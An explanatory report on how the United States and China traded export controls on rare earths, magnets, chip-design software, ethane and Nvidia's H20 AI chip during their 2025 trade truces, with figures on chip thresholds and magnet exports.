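# Chips and rare earths as bargaining chips in the US–China trade truces of 2025

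## Rare earths, AI chips and the laws that control their export

In 2025, as part of a series of temporary trade truces, the United States and China each began to ease export controls in return for the other doing the same. An export control is a legal rule that bars a good, a piece of software or a technology from leaving a country, or reaching certain users, without a government licence. China eased access to rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and to the magnets themselves. The United States eased or suspended controls on chip-design software, AI chips and companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms.

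Both governments had justified their export controls on national security grounds. A government can use such a control to deny a rival a capability whatever the rival offers, or as leverage to get something in return for lifting it. The same legal text can serve either purpose. The main dispute about the truces is whether a government can bargain with a control it introduced for denial and still be believed afterwards when it says the control is for national security.

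### Rare earths and magnets

The rare earths are seventeen metallic elements. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining, and they are so chemically similar that they are difficult to separate. To make magnets, producers crush and concentrate the ore, separate the concentrate into individual oxides, turn the oxides into metals and alloy the metals. A country with a good mine can therefore still depend on others for every later step.

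Permanent magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. A permanent magnet keeps its field without an electric current, so engineers can build a smaller and lighter motor for the same power. The strongest common type combines neodymium with iron and boron, usually with some praseodymium. It goes into electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, data centres and weapons. Heat weakens it, so manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, to keep it strong inside a hot motor. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate even higher temperatures.

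These additives have few substitutes, which is partly why the IEA's 2026 outlook ranked yttrium, which aerospace and defence manufacturers need, and the magnet rare earths among the minerals most exposed to a supply failure. Users can reduce their demand, but not quickly enough to help a factory facing a sudden shortage. According to the IEA, Japan's government and industry cut the country's total rare earth demand by 30 per cent after China restricted exports in 2010.

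China's share of the supply chain grows towards the finished product. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of sintered permanent magnets, up from around half in 2005. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top supplier's share of refining at 85 per cent in 2025, down from more than 90 per cent in 2023, and attributes the fall to new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* puts 2025 mine output of all rare earths, including cheap ones of little use in magnets, at 270,000 tonnes in China and 51,000 in the United States. China's output was 69 per cent of the world total of 390,000 tonnes listed by the trade magazine Light Metal Age.

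Rare earths give Beijing power mainly because carmakers cannot build cars without the magnets made from them. Their price matters much less. Rare earths make up around 40 per cent of the cost of a magnet but less than 1 per cent of the value of a car, and the IEA calculated that tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 per cent. By spring 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, a difference carmakers could afford. Existing magnet plants outside China, including their planned expansions, would meet well under a fifth of the demand the IEA expects outside China in 2035.

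### AI chips and the US thresholds

AI developers use specialised chips for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer queries. They link thousands of chips together for training. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire says the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. He argues for keeping the controls because, in his account, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, and the American lead rests on computing power alone. If he is right, export controls could do much to slow China down only by restricting chips.

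The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers export controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them, supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the restrictions on chips and computers, argues that AI models trained on such chips can help to design weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule came into force too fast. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

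BIS uses a number called total processing performance to separate permitted chips from restricted ones. It is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600. Multiplying by the number of bits allows BIS to compare chips that use different number formats.

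In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined this score with a second test, the speed of the links between chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs the reasoning: AI capability depends on both the power of each chip and the number of chips a developer can network. But the link test was easy to meet. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could keep selling to China by slowing the links without reducing processing power. In its October 2023 revision, BIS (2023) dropped the link test and introduced "performance density", which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could assemble many small, fast chips, each below the limit on the processing score.

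Since then, a chip falls under the stricter band if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A lower band covers chips that come close to those limits. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, it applies to chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

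Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under these limits. The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* show a score of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. The H200 is the full-strength chip of the same Hopper generation, and Nvidia never meant it to meet them. Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the H200, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. Without the shortcut, the speed is 1,979 trillion, the figure used in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying that by eight bits gives a score of 15,832. Both chips use the same piece of silicon, so the H200's density is higher in the same proportion.

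| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | about 19 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20 and almost ten times the limit of 1,600 that applies to a chip this dense. The two chips are much closer in memory. McGuire explains that bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off the chip, often matters more for inference (running models) than raw processing power does. BIS set no limit on bandwidth in October 2023. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but rather good for running them, so both those who called it "degraded" and those who called it dangerous could cite its data sheet.

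### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress declared in the act that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, so BIS can justify a control as a way to protect that lead as well as a way to keep weapons from an enemy. BIS interprets the act as also allowing it to impose a control first and invite comments afterwards, as it did in October 2022.

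The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. It restricts exports by customer, while the chip thresholds restrict them by product. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is the best-known organisation on the list.

BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence for a particular destination. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without a published rule or a comment period. BIS sent Nvidia one covering the H20 chip in April 2025.

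Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy officials use to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. The 2023 rule set this policy for restricted chips bound for China. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on stated conditions, with no presumption of refusal. Moving from the first policy to the second can open a market without changing the thresholds.

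China has built a comparable set of tools, most of them controlled by its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs export licensing and much of China's trade retaliation. The basic tool is the licence, which is governed by the Export Control Law and its regulations on dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). Exporters must classify their goods and apply to MOFCOM, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). MOFCOM can also issue a general licence, which covers many shipments to approved customers over a period.

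MOFCOM can also restrict named foreign companies through two lists. It can put a firm on its unreliable entity list and bar it from trading with China or investing there, so the firm can lose its Chinese customers as well as its Chinese suppliers. Its export control list names foreign organisations to which Chinese exporters may not ship dual-use goods, and is the closer counterpart of the American Entity List.

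### From refusal to bargain to the measures of April 2025

Before 2025, US officials said the chip controls were not open to negotiation. When Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's Commerce Secretary, visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese leaders asked her to reduce the controls on technology with possible military uses. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (McDonald, 2023, *Gina Raimondo’s double message to China*). The two governments did agree on that trip to exchange information about export controls, but Raimondo described this as transparency about enforcement and ruled out compromise there too, according to PBS's *U.S., China agree to talk export controls*. She was blunter about the purpose of the controls in a speech that December, saying that the United States was a couple of years ahead in AI and chips and "No way are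 we going to let them catch up" (quoted in CSIS, 2025).

Raimondo's refusal to bargain was clear, but it was easy to maintain at the time. When she spoke in Beijing, MOFCOM did not yet require export licences for the rare earths and magnets it would restrict in 2025, so refusing did not put American car factories at risk.

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on imports from most of the world. China retaliated, and the two governments kept raising tariffs in response to each other. By the middle of the month the additional US tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145 per cent and the Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125 per cent. Rates that high make most trade unprofitable, so neither government had much to gain by raising them further.

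China's more effective reply was already in force. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), issued jointly with the customs administration on 4 April and effective that day, required export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, and three kinds of magnet: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing terbium and neodymium magnets containing dysprosium. Neodymium itself is not on the list. MOFCOM chose the additives and the magnets that are hardest to replace at high temperatures.

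The controls applied to every destination and were not formally an embargo. China justified them on grounds of national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, in much the same terms that BIS uses for chips. But exporters must now declare whether each shipment contains controlled items, and customs officers who doubt a declaration can hold the goods while they check, which may also delay magnets that need no licence. The IEA reports that exports of the seven elements and their magnets fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets. Some cut production, and a few plants stopped for a time.

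## The Geneva truce and the London deal, May to July 2025

### The joint statement of 12 May

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025 and agreed to lower their tariffs while talks continued. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) sets out the terms, which the two governments announced on 12 May. The United States had put a 34 per cent duty on Chinese goods on 2 April and raised it twice within a week as China retaliated. In Geneva it agreed to cancel both increases, suspend 24 points of the original 34 for an initial 90 days and keep the remaining 10. China agreed to do the same with its tariffs. Counting duties from earlier in the year, the additional US tariffs fell from 145 to 30 per cent, and the Chinese ones from 125 to 10 per cent.

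The negotiators cited each tariff order by number but were much vaguer about other trade restrictions. China promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April. The Geneva statement doesn't list these countermeasures or mention rare earths.

It is unclear from the wording whether the promise covered China's new licensing rules for rare earths. MOFCOM introduced the rules on 4 April, two days after the cut-off date, so they were recent enough, unlike China's older controls on gallium, germanium and graphite. They were also non-tariff measures. It is less clear whether they were "countermeasures". MOFCOM blacklisted a group of American companies, also on 4 April, which suggests retaliation, but China's stated grounds for the rules were national security and non-proliferation. It is even less clear whether the rules were "against the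 United States", because Chinese exporters needed a licence to ship the controlled metals and magnets to any country.

MOFCOM's first steps followed the narrow reading and left the rare-earth rules in force. On 14 May it suspended its measures against 17 American organisations on its unreliable entity list and 28 on its export control list, according to Geopolitechs' *China removed non-tariff retaliation*. The promise clearly covered these organisations because they were all American and had been listed on 4 or 9 April.

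For the 28 organisations on the export control list, the suspension replaced a ban on dual-use exports with a licensing requirement. Chinese companies that wanted to send them dual-use goods still had to apply to MOFCOM, which would approve applications that met its requirements. Rare-earth exporters already faced a licensing requirement rather than a ban, so China could argue that it had nothing left to suspend for them.

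Some evidence suggests that the negotiators did discuss rare earths. John Bozzella, who heads the main American carmakers' association, said the magnet shortage had come up in Geneva with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to Ford Authority's *Ford-Backed Group Says U.S. Plants Could Shut Down Within Weeks* (2025). Greer said China had agreed to lift the restrictions on magnets. In *China, U.S. Blame Each Other for Stalled Trade Talks* (2025), the Chinese business news outlet Caixin also interpreted the promise as covering rare-earth exports. Caixin had no reason to favour the American version, but it was summarising the deal three weeks later and did not cite a record of the talks. The American account of the talks is therefore plausible, but the Chinese reading fits the published text better.

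The United States promised nothing about export controls. Neither the joint statement nor the White House fact sheet of the same day addressed them, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US and China agree to framework addressing export control issues*. Under the text, BIS was therefore free to tighten its own controls during the truce, and it began to do so the next day.

### New US restrictions and accusations of bad faith

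On 13 May BIS warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (BIS, 2025) argues that any Chinese chip above the US performance thresholds was probably designed with American software or made on equipment that depends on American technology. Its designer would then have needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. If they had no licence, the chip is the product of a violation, and US rules forbid anyone to knowingly buy, use or service it. BIS said it would presume that this applies to three Ascend models, the 910B, 910C and 910D, and listed imprisonment among the possible penalties.

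BIS presented the guidance as advice about an existing rule, but Beijing saw it as a new and very broad restriction, since it could make a Chinese company liable for using a Chinese chip in China. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, the guidance was one of the main reasons for China's frustration with the truce. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) reported that the Chinese government thought the new controls went against "the spirit" of the Geneva talks. The government had little else to appeal to, because the only passage of the joint statement that bears on new American controls is a line in the preamble about mutual opening, cooperation and respect.

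Washington complained that Chinese licences for rare earths were arriving too slowly. MOFCOM gave no sign that it regarded the licensing rules as temporary. At its press conference on 29 May, a reporter asked under what conditions China would cancel or suspend them. The spokeswoman, He Yongqian, named no conditions. She replied that controlling dual-use goods is common international practice and referred the reporter to Chinese law (MOFCOM, 2025).

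By then the US Commerce Department had started to retaliate by sending companies "is informed" letters like the one its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent Nvidia about the H20 chip. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that such letters had previously covered specific customers, while these covered all of China.

Several of the letters concerned the software engineers use to design and test chips. Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany dominate this business. BIS's letter to Cadence was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, just after publishing its quarterly results, and withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year the same day (Synopsys 2025). The restriction applied to any transaction with a party in China, and to Chinese military users anywhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according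 to Kirkland & Ellis's (2025) summary of Cadence's public filing.

BIS gave the same reason for restricting ethane, a component of natural gas that chemical companies turn into plastics. Its letter to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas company that runs export terminals, was also dated 23 May. The company told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that BIS was worried about China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The military argument is much easier to make for software that can help design chips for weapons than for a raw material for plastics. The ethane restriction also cost American producers dearly, because China had bought 227,000 of the 492,000 barrels a day that the United States exported in 2024, or 46 per cent.

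The Commerce Department targeted jet engines too. It suspended some of the licences that let American companies supply COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Standard's *US suspends sales of some US technologies to China's airplane maker COMAC*. COMAC's C919 airliner uses an engine made by GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. The New York Times's sources described the suspension as a response to China's restrictions on minerals. The department also restricted some nuclear materials, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students.

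US officials were fairly open about using the restrictions as leverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television on 11 June that "if you want to annoy us", the United States is "strong enough to annoy you back equally". He compared the magnets to a card that China had played and the US restrictions to the card that Washington played in return. *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, adds that the Commerce Department imposed some of the restrictions without telling the other agencies normally involved in such decisions. Leaving them out makes more sense if the aim was to raise pressure quickly before a negotiation than if it was to handle a military risk.

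The quarrel became public on 30 May. Trump wrote on social media that China "HAS TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US". *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths* (Ma, 2025) reported that Greer accused China of "slow rolling" its compliance. Neither man threatened higher tariffs. Two days earlier, a US trade court had ruled that many of Trump's tariffs were unlawful, and although an appeals court quickly reinstated them, tariffs had become a less reliable means of pressure.

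MOFCOM replied on 2 June that the United States was the one undermining the Geneva consensus, citing the Ascend guidance, the software restrictions and the student visas. It also described its own promise more narrowly than before, saying China had cancelled or suspended the measures aimed at the US "reciprocal tariffs", Trump's name for the duties of 2 April (Global Times, *US seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva*, 2025). Under that wording, China owed nothing on the rare-earth rules if they were about non-proliferation, as it maintained. On 3 June a reporter asked whether China would speed up the licences, and the Foreign Ministry's spokesman referred the question to the "competent authorities" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2025*, 2025).

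### Car plants and magnet exports

Ford is the clearest case of a carmaker that had to stop work. It idled the Chicago factory that builds its Explorer for a week in May because of a rare-earth shortage, according to Fortune's *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is day to day* (2025). The shortage began before the truce. Frank Mrvan, a local congressman, told a hearing on 7 May that the plant lacked critical minerals for its braking systems. Ford said only that it had brought forward a week of planned downtime, according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*, so it may have lost less than a full week's output.

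The Chicago stoppage therefore shows that the April rules caused damage, but it is poor evidence that China broke a promise it made on 12 May. Ford offers better evidence. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said on 13 June that the company was still living "hand-to-mouth" on magnets. MOFCOM had by then given temporary export licences to suppliers of the three largest American carmakers, according to a Reuters report cited in Claims Journal's *Ford Struggles With Supply of Rare Earth Magnets, CEO Says* (2025).

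Chinese customs data show how far magnet exports fell and then recovered. The table combines figures from GDN Online, Creamer Media's *China's rare earth magnet exports hit six-month high in July*, Fortune's *Greer says U.S.-China talks ‘about halfway there’ on rare earths* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). The April and June totals are estimates based on the reported monthly changes.

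| 2025 | China's exports of rare-earth magnets (tonnes) | Of which to the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| April | about 2,600 | – |
| May | 1,238 | 46 |
| June | about 3,200 | 353 |
| July | 5,577 | 619 |

Exports in April were half those in March. In May they were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier and the lowest for any month since February 2020. By July they were 5.7 per cent higher than a year earlier.

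Much of the fall did not require MOFCOM to refuse any licences. All rare-earth magnets share one customs code, whether or not they contain the controlled metals, as the metals-data firm SMM (2025) explained, so customs checks also held up magnets without those metals. The drop from April to May also looks steeper than it was, because exporters could ship freely for the first few days of April.

American buyers did worse than others at the low point. The United States received under 4 per cent of China's magnet exports in May and about 11 per cent in June and July. Chinese licensing officials may have been harder on American customers, but American importers who expected the 145 per cent duty to fall also had good reason to postpone orders.

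The July total is an uncertain measure of the recovery because ordinary magnets share a code with the heat-resistant ones that China had restricted. Total tonnage could therefore return to normal while the restricted kinds stayed scarce. In early August, Greer still said the two countries were only "about halfway there" on rare earths. Exports of the rare earths themselves, which customs counts separately from magnets, rose from $41 million in July to $55 million in August but were still 25.6 per cent lower than a year before, according to Value the Markets' *China's export growth slows in August*.

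### The London framework

Bessent said at the end of May that the talks were stuck and might need the two presidents to get involved. Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone on 5 June, for the first time since Trump's inauguration. CSIS notes that Xi usually avoids direct talks unless the outcome is arranged in advance, and that Chinese state media emphasized that Trump had asked for the call. The two presidents agreed to send negotiators to London the following week.

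The London talks took nearly 20 hours over 9 and 10 June, according to *London Calling* (2025), a note by the consultancy American Global Strategies. Lutnick joined Bessent and Greer for the United States, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, accompanied Vice Premier He Lifeng. Lutnick and Wang head the ministries that issue their countries' export licences. On the first day, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the Americans wanted a handshake on rare earths, GDN Online reported.

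China had already begun approving exports faster in the days before the meeting, according to RANE's *U.S.-China Framework to Implement Trade Deal Will Only Temporarily Ease Tensions* (2025). On the evening of 10 June, the negotiators announced a "framework" to carry out the Geneva agreement. Lutnick said the dispute over rare earths and magnets would be resolved as a fundamental part of it. He said the measures the United States had imposed "when those rare earths were not coming" should come off in turn, according to Egypt Independent. The next day, Trump announced that China would supply magnets and any necessary rare earths "up front".

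The two governments did not publish the text of the London deal, and they confirmed its details only in late June. The date of signature is uncertain. Lutnick gave it as 24 June, but Trump said on 26 June that the two countries had signed "yesterday". The closest thing to official terms is a MOFCOM statement of 27 June, quoted in The Washington Times (2025). It said that China would review and approve applications to export controlled goods "that meet the conditions in accordance with the law", and that the United States would "cancel a series of restrictive measures taken against China accordingly".

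The United States agreed to remove its restrictions, but China agreed only to process applications under rules that it kept. MOFCOM set no quantity or deadline and would still decide which applications met the conditions. CSIS saw China's refusal to scrap the rules as a sign that China was growing more confident in its power over supplies that other countries cannot replace.

The Wall Street Journal reported that China also limited the licences for American companies to six months, according to investingLive's *Its been a hectic 24 hours for US-China trade negotiations* (2025), but neither government confirmed it. If the report is right, a licence granted in June would expire in December, and MOFCOM could cut off a customer by not renewing it. A carmaker with such a licence could run its factories but could not safely plan a year ahead.

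Washington also held back ethane deliveries until the licences came through. Reuters' *Enterprise Products Partners LP Faces Regulatory Restrictions on Ethane Exports to China* (2025) reported that a BIS letter of 25 June allowed the company to load ethane onto ships, send them abroad and anchor them at foreign ports, but not to deliver the cargo to anyone in China without further permission. Three weeks earlier, BIS had announced that it intended to refuse licences for three of the company's cargoes. The new letter let the ethane move close to Chinese buyers while BIS kept control of delivery, an arrangement that would have made little sense if the gas had really posed a military risk.

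The US Energy Information Administration had already treated the restriction as negotiable. In June it cut its forecast of ethane exports by 80,000 barrels a day for 2025 and 177,000 for 2026, but said it would raise the forecast if trade negotiations led to looser licensing (EIA, 2025).

The software restrictions ended on 2 July, after less than six weeks. Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had rescinded its letter of 29 May "effective immediately" and that it was working to restore its Chinese customers' access. Cadence reported the same in a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*, and Siemens received a similar notice. BIS had cited military use as its reason for the restrictions, but neither Synopsys nor Cadence mentioned any new safeguard against it.

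By 3 July the United States had also lifted the restrictions on ethane and jet engines, and GE Aerospace confirmed on 7 July that it was delivering engines to China again (Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*). Later that month Enterprise, whose co-chief executive, Jim Teague, supports Trump, complained that actions such as the ethane restrictions "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire" (Blum, 2025, *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration’s ethane export ban to China*).

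BIS kept the Ascend guidance in place, although China had named it as one of its main grievances. The London deal removed American restrictions that were a few weeks old, but it did not cover the older and more important limits on advanced chips. Lutnick said on 11 June that the United States would not give China its "best chips", and Hassett ruled out relaxing the restriction on the H20, though the administration reversed that position in July. Negotiators met again in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025), they agreed to continue the tariff suspension beyond its expiry on 12 August.

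### Was London the first swap of this kind?

Bloomberg reporters called the London talks a "seismic change" because American export controls were now openly negotiable. Gina Raimondo had refused to negotiate over them in 2023, although CSIS points out that the Biden administration held no trade negotiations with China on this scale and so never faced quite the same choice. Trump had already eased an export restriction during trade talks with China in 2018, for the telecommunications company ZTE.

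ZTE had admitted to breaking US sanctions by selling equipment to Iran. In April 2018 BIS found that the company had then lied about punishing the staff responsible, and it barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and had to stop most of its operations within weeks. Xi personally asked Trump for relief, and Trump took up the cause on Twitter, writing "Too many jobs in China lost". In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and pay for a compliance team that BIS would choose. BIS lifted the ban in July.

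In both cases, a government cut off a part that a foreign manufacturer could not replace, production stopped, and the presidents took over a matter that licensing officials would normally have handled. In 2018 the manufacturer was Chinese and the part was American; in 2025 the reverse was true. Both times, the United States gave up a restriction it had imposed only weeks or months earlier.

The two cases differ in the purpose of the restriction and in who made concessions to end it. The ZTE ban punished one company's offences, and the US lifted it after the company paid a fine and replaced its management, much as a prosecutor settles a case. The May 2025 restrictions applied to a whole country, and BIS justified them by the risk of military use. Synopsys's Chinese customers paid no fine and changed nothing about their business. The restrictions ended because the Chinese government granted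 licences for rare earths, which have no bearing on whether chip-design software is dangerous in Chinese hands.

Greer defended the administration by saying the London talks were entirely about "getting to full compliance" with the Geneva agreement, which would make the American restrictions a way of enforcing an existing promise. That defence is weak because the Geneva text does not clearly cover rare earths. And even if China had broken its word, BIS did not tell Cadence or Enterprise that it was imposing the restrictions to enforce a trade agreement.

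The United States had eased an export restriction during trade talks before. In 2025, however, it openly imposed export controls on China for the first time in order to trade them away, and it received minerals in return. CSIS also considers the use of deliberately short-lived controls against China to be new.

How much the United States conceded is less clear. On the favourable view, it gave up nothing it had held before 12 May, and the magnets began to arrive. According to Bloomberg, this relieved some of the officials and advisers who want a harder line on China, but they also feared that larger concessions would follow. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took no position on whether the software and engine restrictions mattered for security. He worried that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls", and that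 China and other countries would keep pressing for this. The talks were already affecting planned controls. Even before London, officials were debating when to issue a draft rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies so that it would not disrupt the negotiations.

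## The ban on Nvidia's H20 chip and its reversal

### The licence requirement of April 2025

The United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip a month before the Geneva truce, and gave a more specific reason than it later gave for restricting chip-design software or ethane. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered in any of those countries. They were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Nvidia's filing of 15 April. On 14 April, they told the company that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

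The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two, so Nvidia could no longer get around the controls by cutting processing power alone, as it had under the 2023 rules. At the same time, the Commerce Department restricted the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, as Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

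The H20 is a weak processor, but its fast links allow a buyer to combine many of them into a supercomputer. US rules define a supercomputer by the processing power of the whole system. About 4,550 H20s would reach the threshold of 200 petaflops, or 200 million billion operations per second, according to a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China. BIS already restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers, but that rule depended on how the customer planned to use them. From April, Nvidia needed a licence for every H20 it sent to China.

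Nvidia at first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and on supplies it had promised to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to the results Nvidia (2025) published on 28 May. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, more than a tenth of its revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected the restriction to reduce its sales by about $8 billion over the following three months.

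Most of the evidence suggests that the United States restricted the H20 to deny China the chip, although the timing suggests a bargaining motive. The restriction came five days after China introduced its rare-earth rules, in the middle of the tariff escalation. But officials called the requirement indefinite, and it addressed a real gap in the 2023 rules. In June, when the administration was openly trading away other restrictions, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett still ruled out relaxing this one. The H20 is therefore a better test than the software or ethane restrictions of what happens when a government bargains over a control it seems to have introduced for security.

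### Washington's explanations in July 2025

Nvidia announced on 14 July that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again. It said the US government had assured it that the licences would be granted, and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier. Chinese companies were scrambling to place orders, according to a Reuters report cited in w.media's *China firms queue to buy Nvidia H20 AI chips* (2025). The licence requirement stayed in place, but the administration had changed its mind about granting licences, less than two weeks after BIS lifted the restrictions on chip-design software.

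Officials explained the decision mainly in television interviews. The table puts their explanations next to the original reason for the restriction. Its sources are NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025), Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*, the financial news service MNI and Export Compliance Daily (2025).

| Date (2025) | Speaker | Explanation |
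|---|---|---|
| 9 April | US officials, to Nvidia | The chips might be used in a Chinese supercomputer |
| 15 July | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | The United States promised "in the magnets deal" to resume sales |
| 15 July | Lutnick | The H20 is only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip |
| 15 July | Lutnick | Sales keep Chinese companies using American technology |
| 15 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The decision is part of a "mosaic" of talks with Beijing |
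| 23 July | Lutnick | The United States offered the chip in exchange for magnets, and it is now comparable to Huawei's best |

Some of these explanations are compatible. Bessent's mosaic is a vaguer version of Lutnick's magnet deal. A weak chip can also be useful in a trade if China wants it and the United States loses little by selling it. On that reading, Washington made a small concession and got the magnets its car factories needed to run again.

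The argument that selling the H20 keeps China dependent on American technology is harder to reconcile with the magnet deal. If the sales help the United States by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips and software, Washington should have wanted them whether or not any magnets arrived, and allowing them would hardly be a concession. If Chinese leaders believed the argument, they also had a good reason to turn the chip down.

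None of the July explanations addresses the concern about supercomputers. Lutnick came closest on 23 July, when he said the administration had first seen the H20 as "a pretty powerful chip" and suggested that it had since fallen behind. But little had changed since April. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were already in full production by May, and the H20 was still as easy to link into a large system. Lutnick also said Trump had decided that China could buy the chips "if things are going well". Good relations might make Washington less worried about how China would use a supercomputer, without making it any harder for China to build one.

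It is also unclear when the United States made its offer. Lutnick said it was part of the magnet deal, which NTD took to mean the Geneva and London talks. On the first day in London, Hassett had ruled out any relaxation, so Washington may have changed its position later in the talks or in the weeks after them. MOFCOM's summary of the unpublished London deal did not name the H20.

China did not publicly confirm that it had asked for the H20. On 18 July MOFCOM said the United States had approved the sales on its own initiative, and called on Washington to remove more restrictions. This position suited China, because if it had not asked for the chip, it owed nothing in return and could keep pressing for the better chips that were still restricted. Lutnick had the opposite incentive, because presenting the sales as an exchange for magnets made the reversal look less like a favour to Nvidia. Without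 the text of the deal, it is unclear from these accounts who raised the matter first.

### How useful was the H20?

The industry analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, estimated that the H20 had 14 per cent of the processing throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip, and doubted that Nvidia could sell it outside China. The official processing scores of the H20 and H200 imply a similar figure, 15 per cent. Such low throughput is a severe handicap for training large models. Training processes huge batches of text at once, so the chip does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches from memory, and training speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate.

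Running a finished model depends more on memory speed than on processing power. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory but does only a little arithmetic on each number. An H20 can move 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and write at most 57 tokens a second for one user. An H200 has almost seven times the processing power, but its limit is about 69 tokens a second, only 1.2 times as high.

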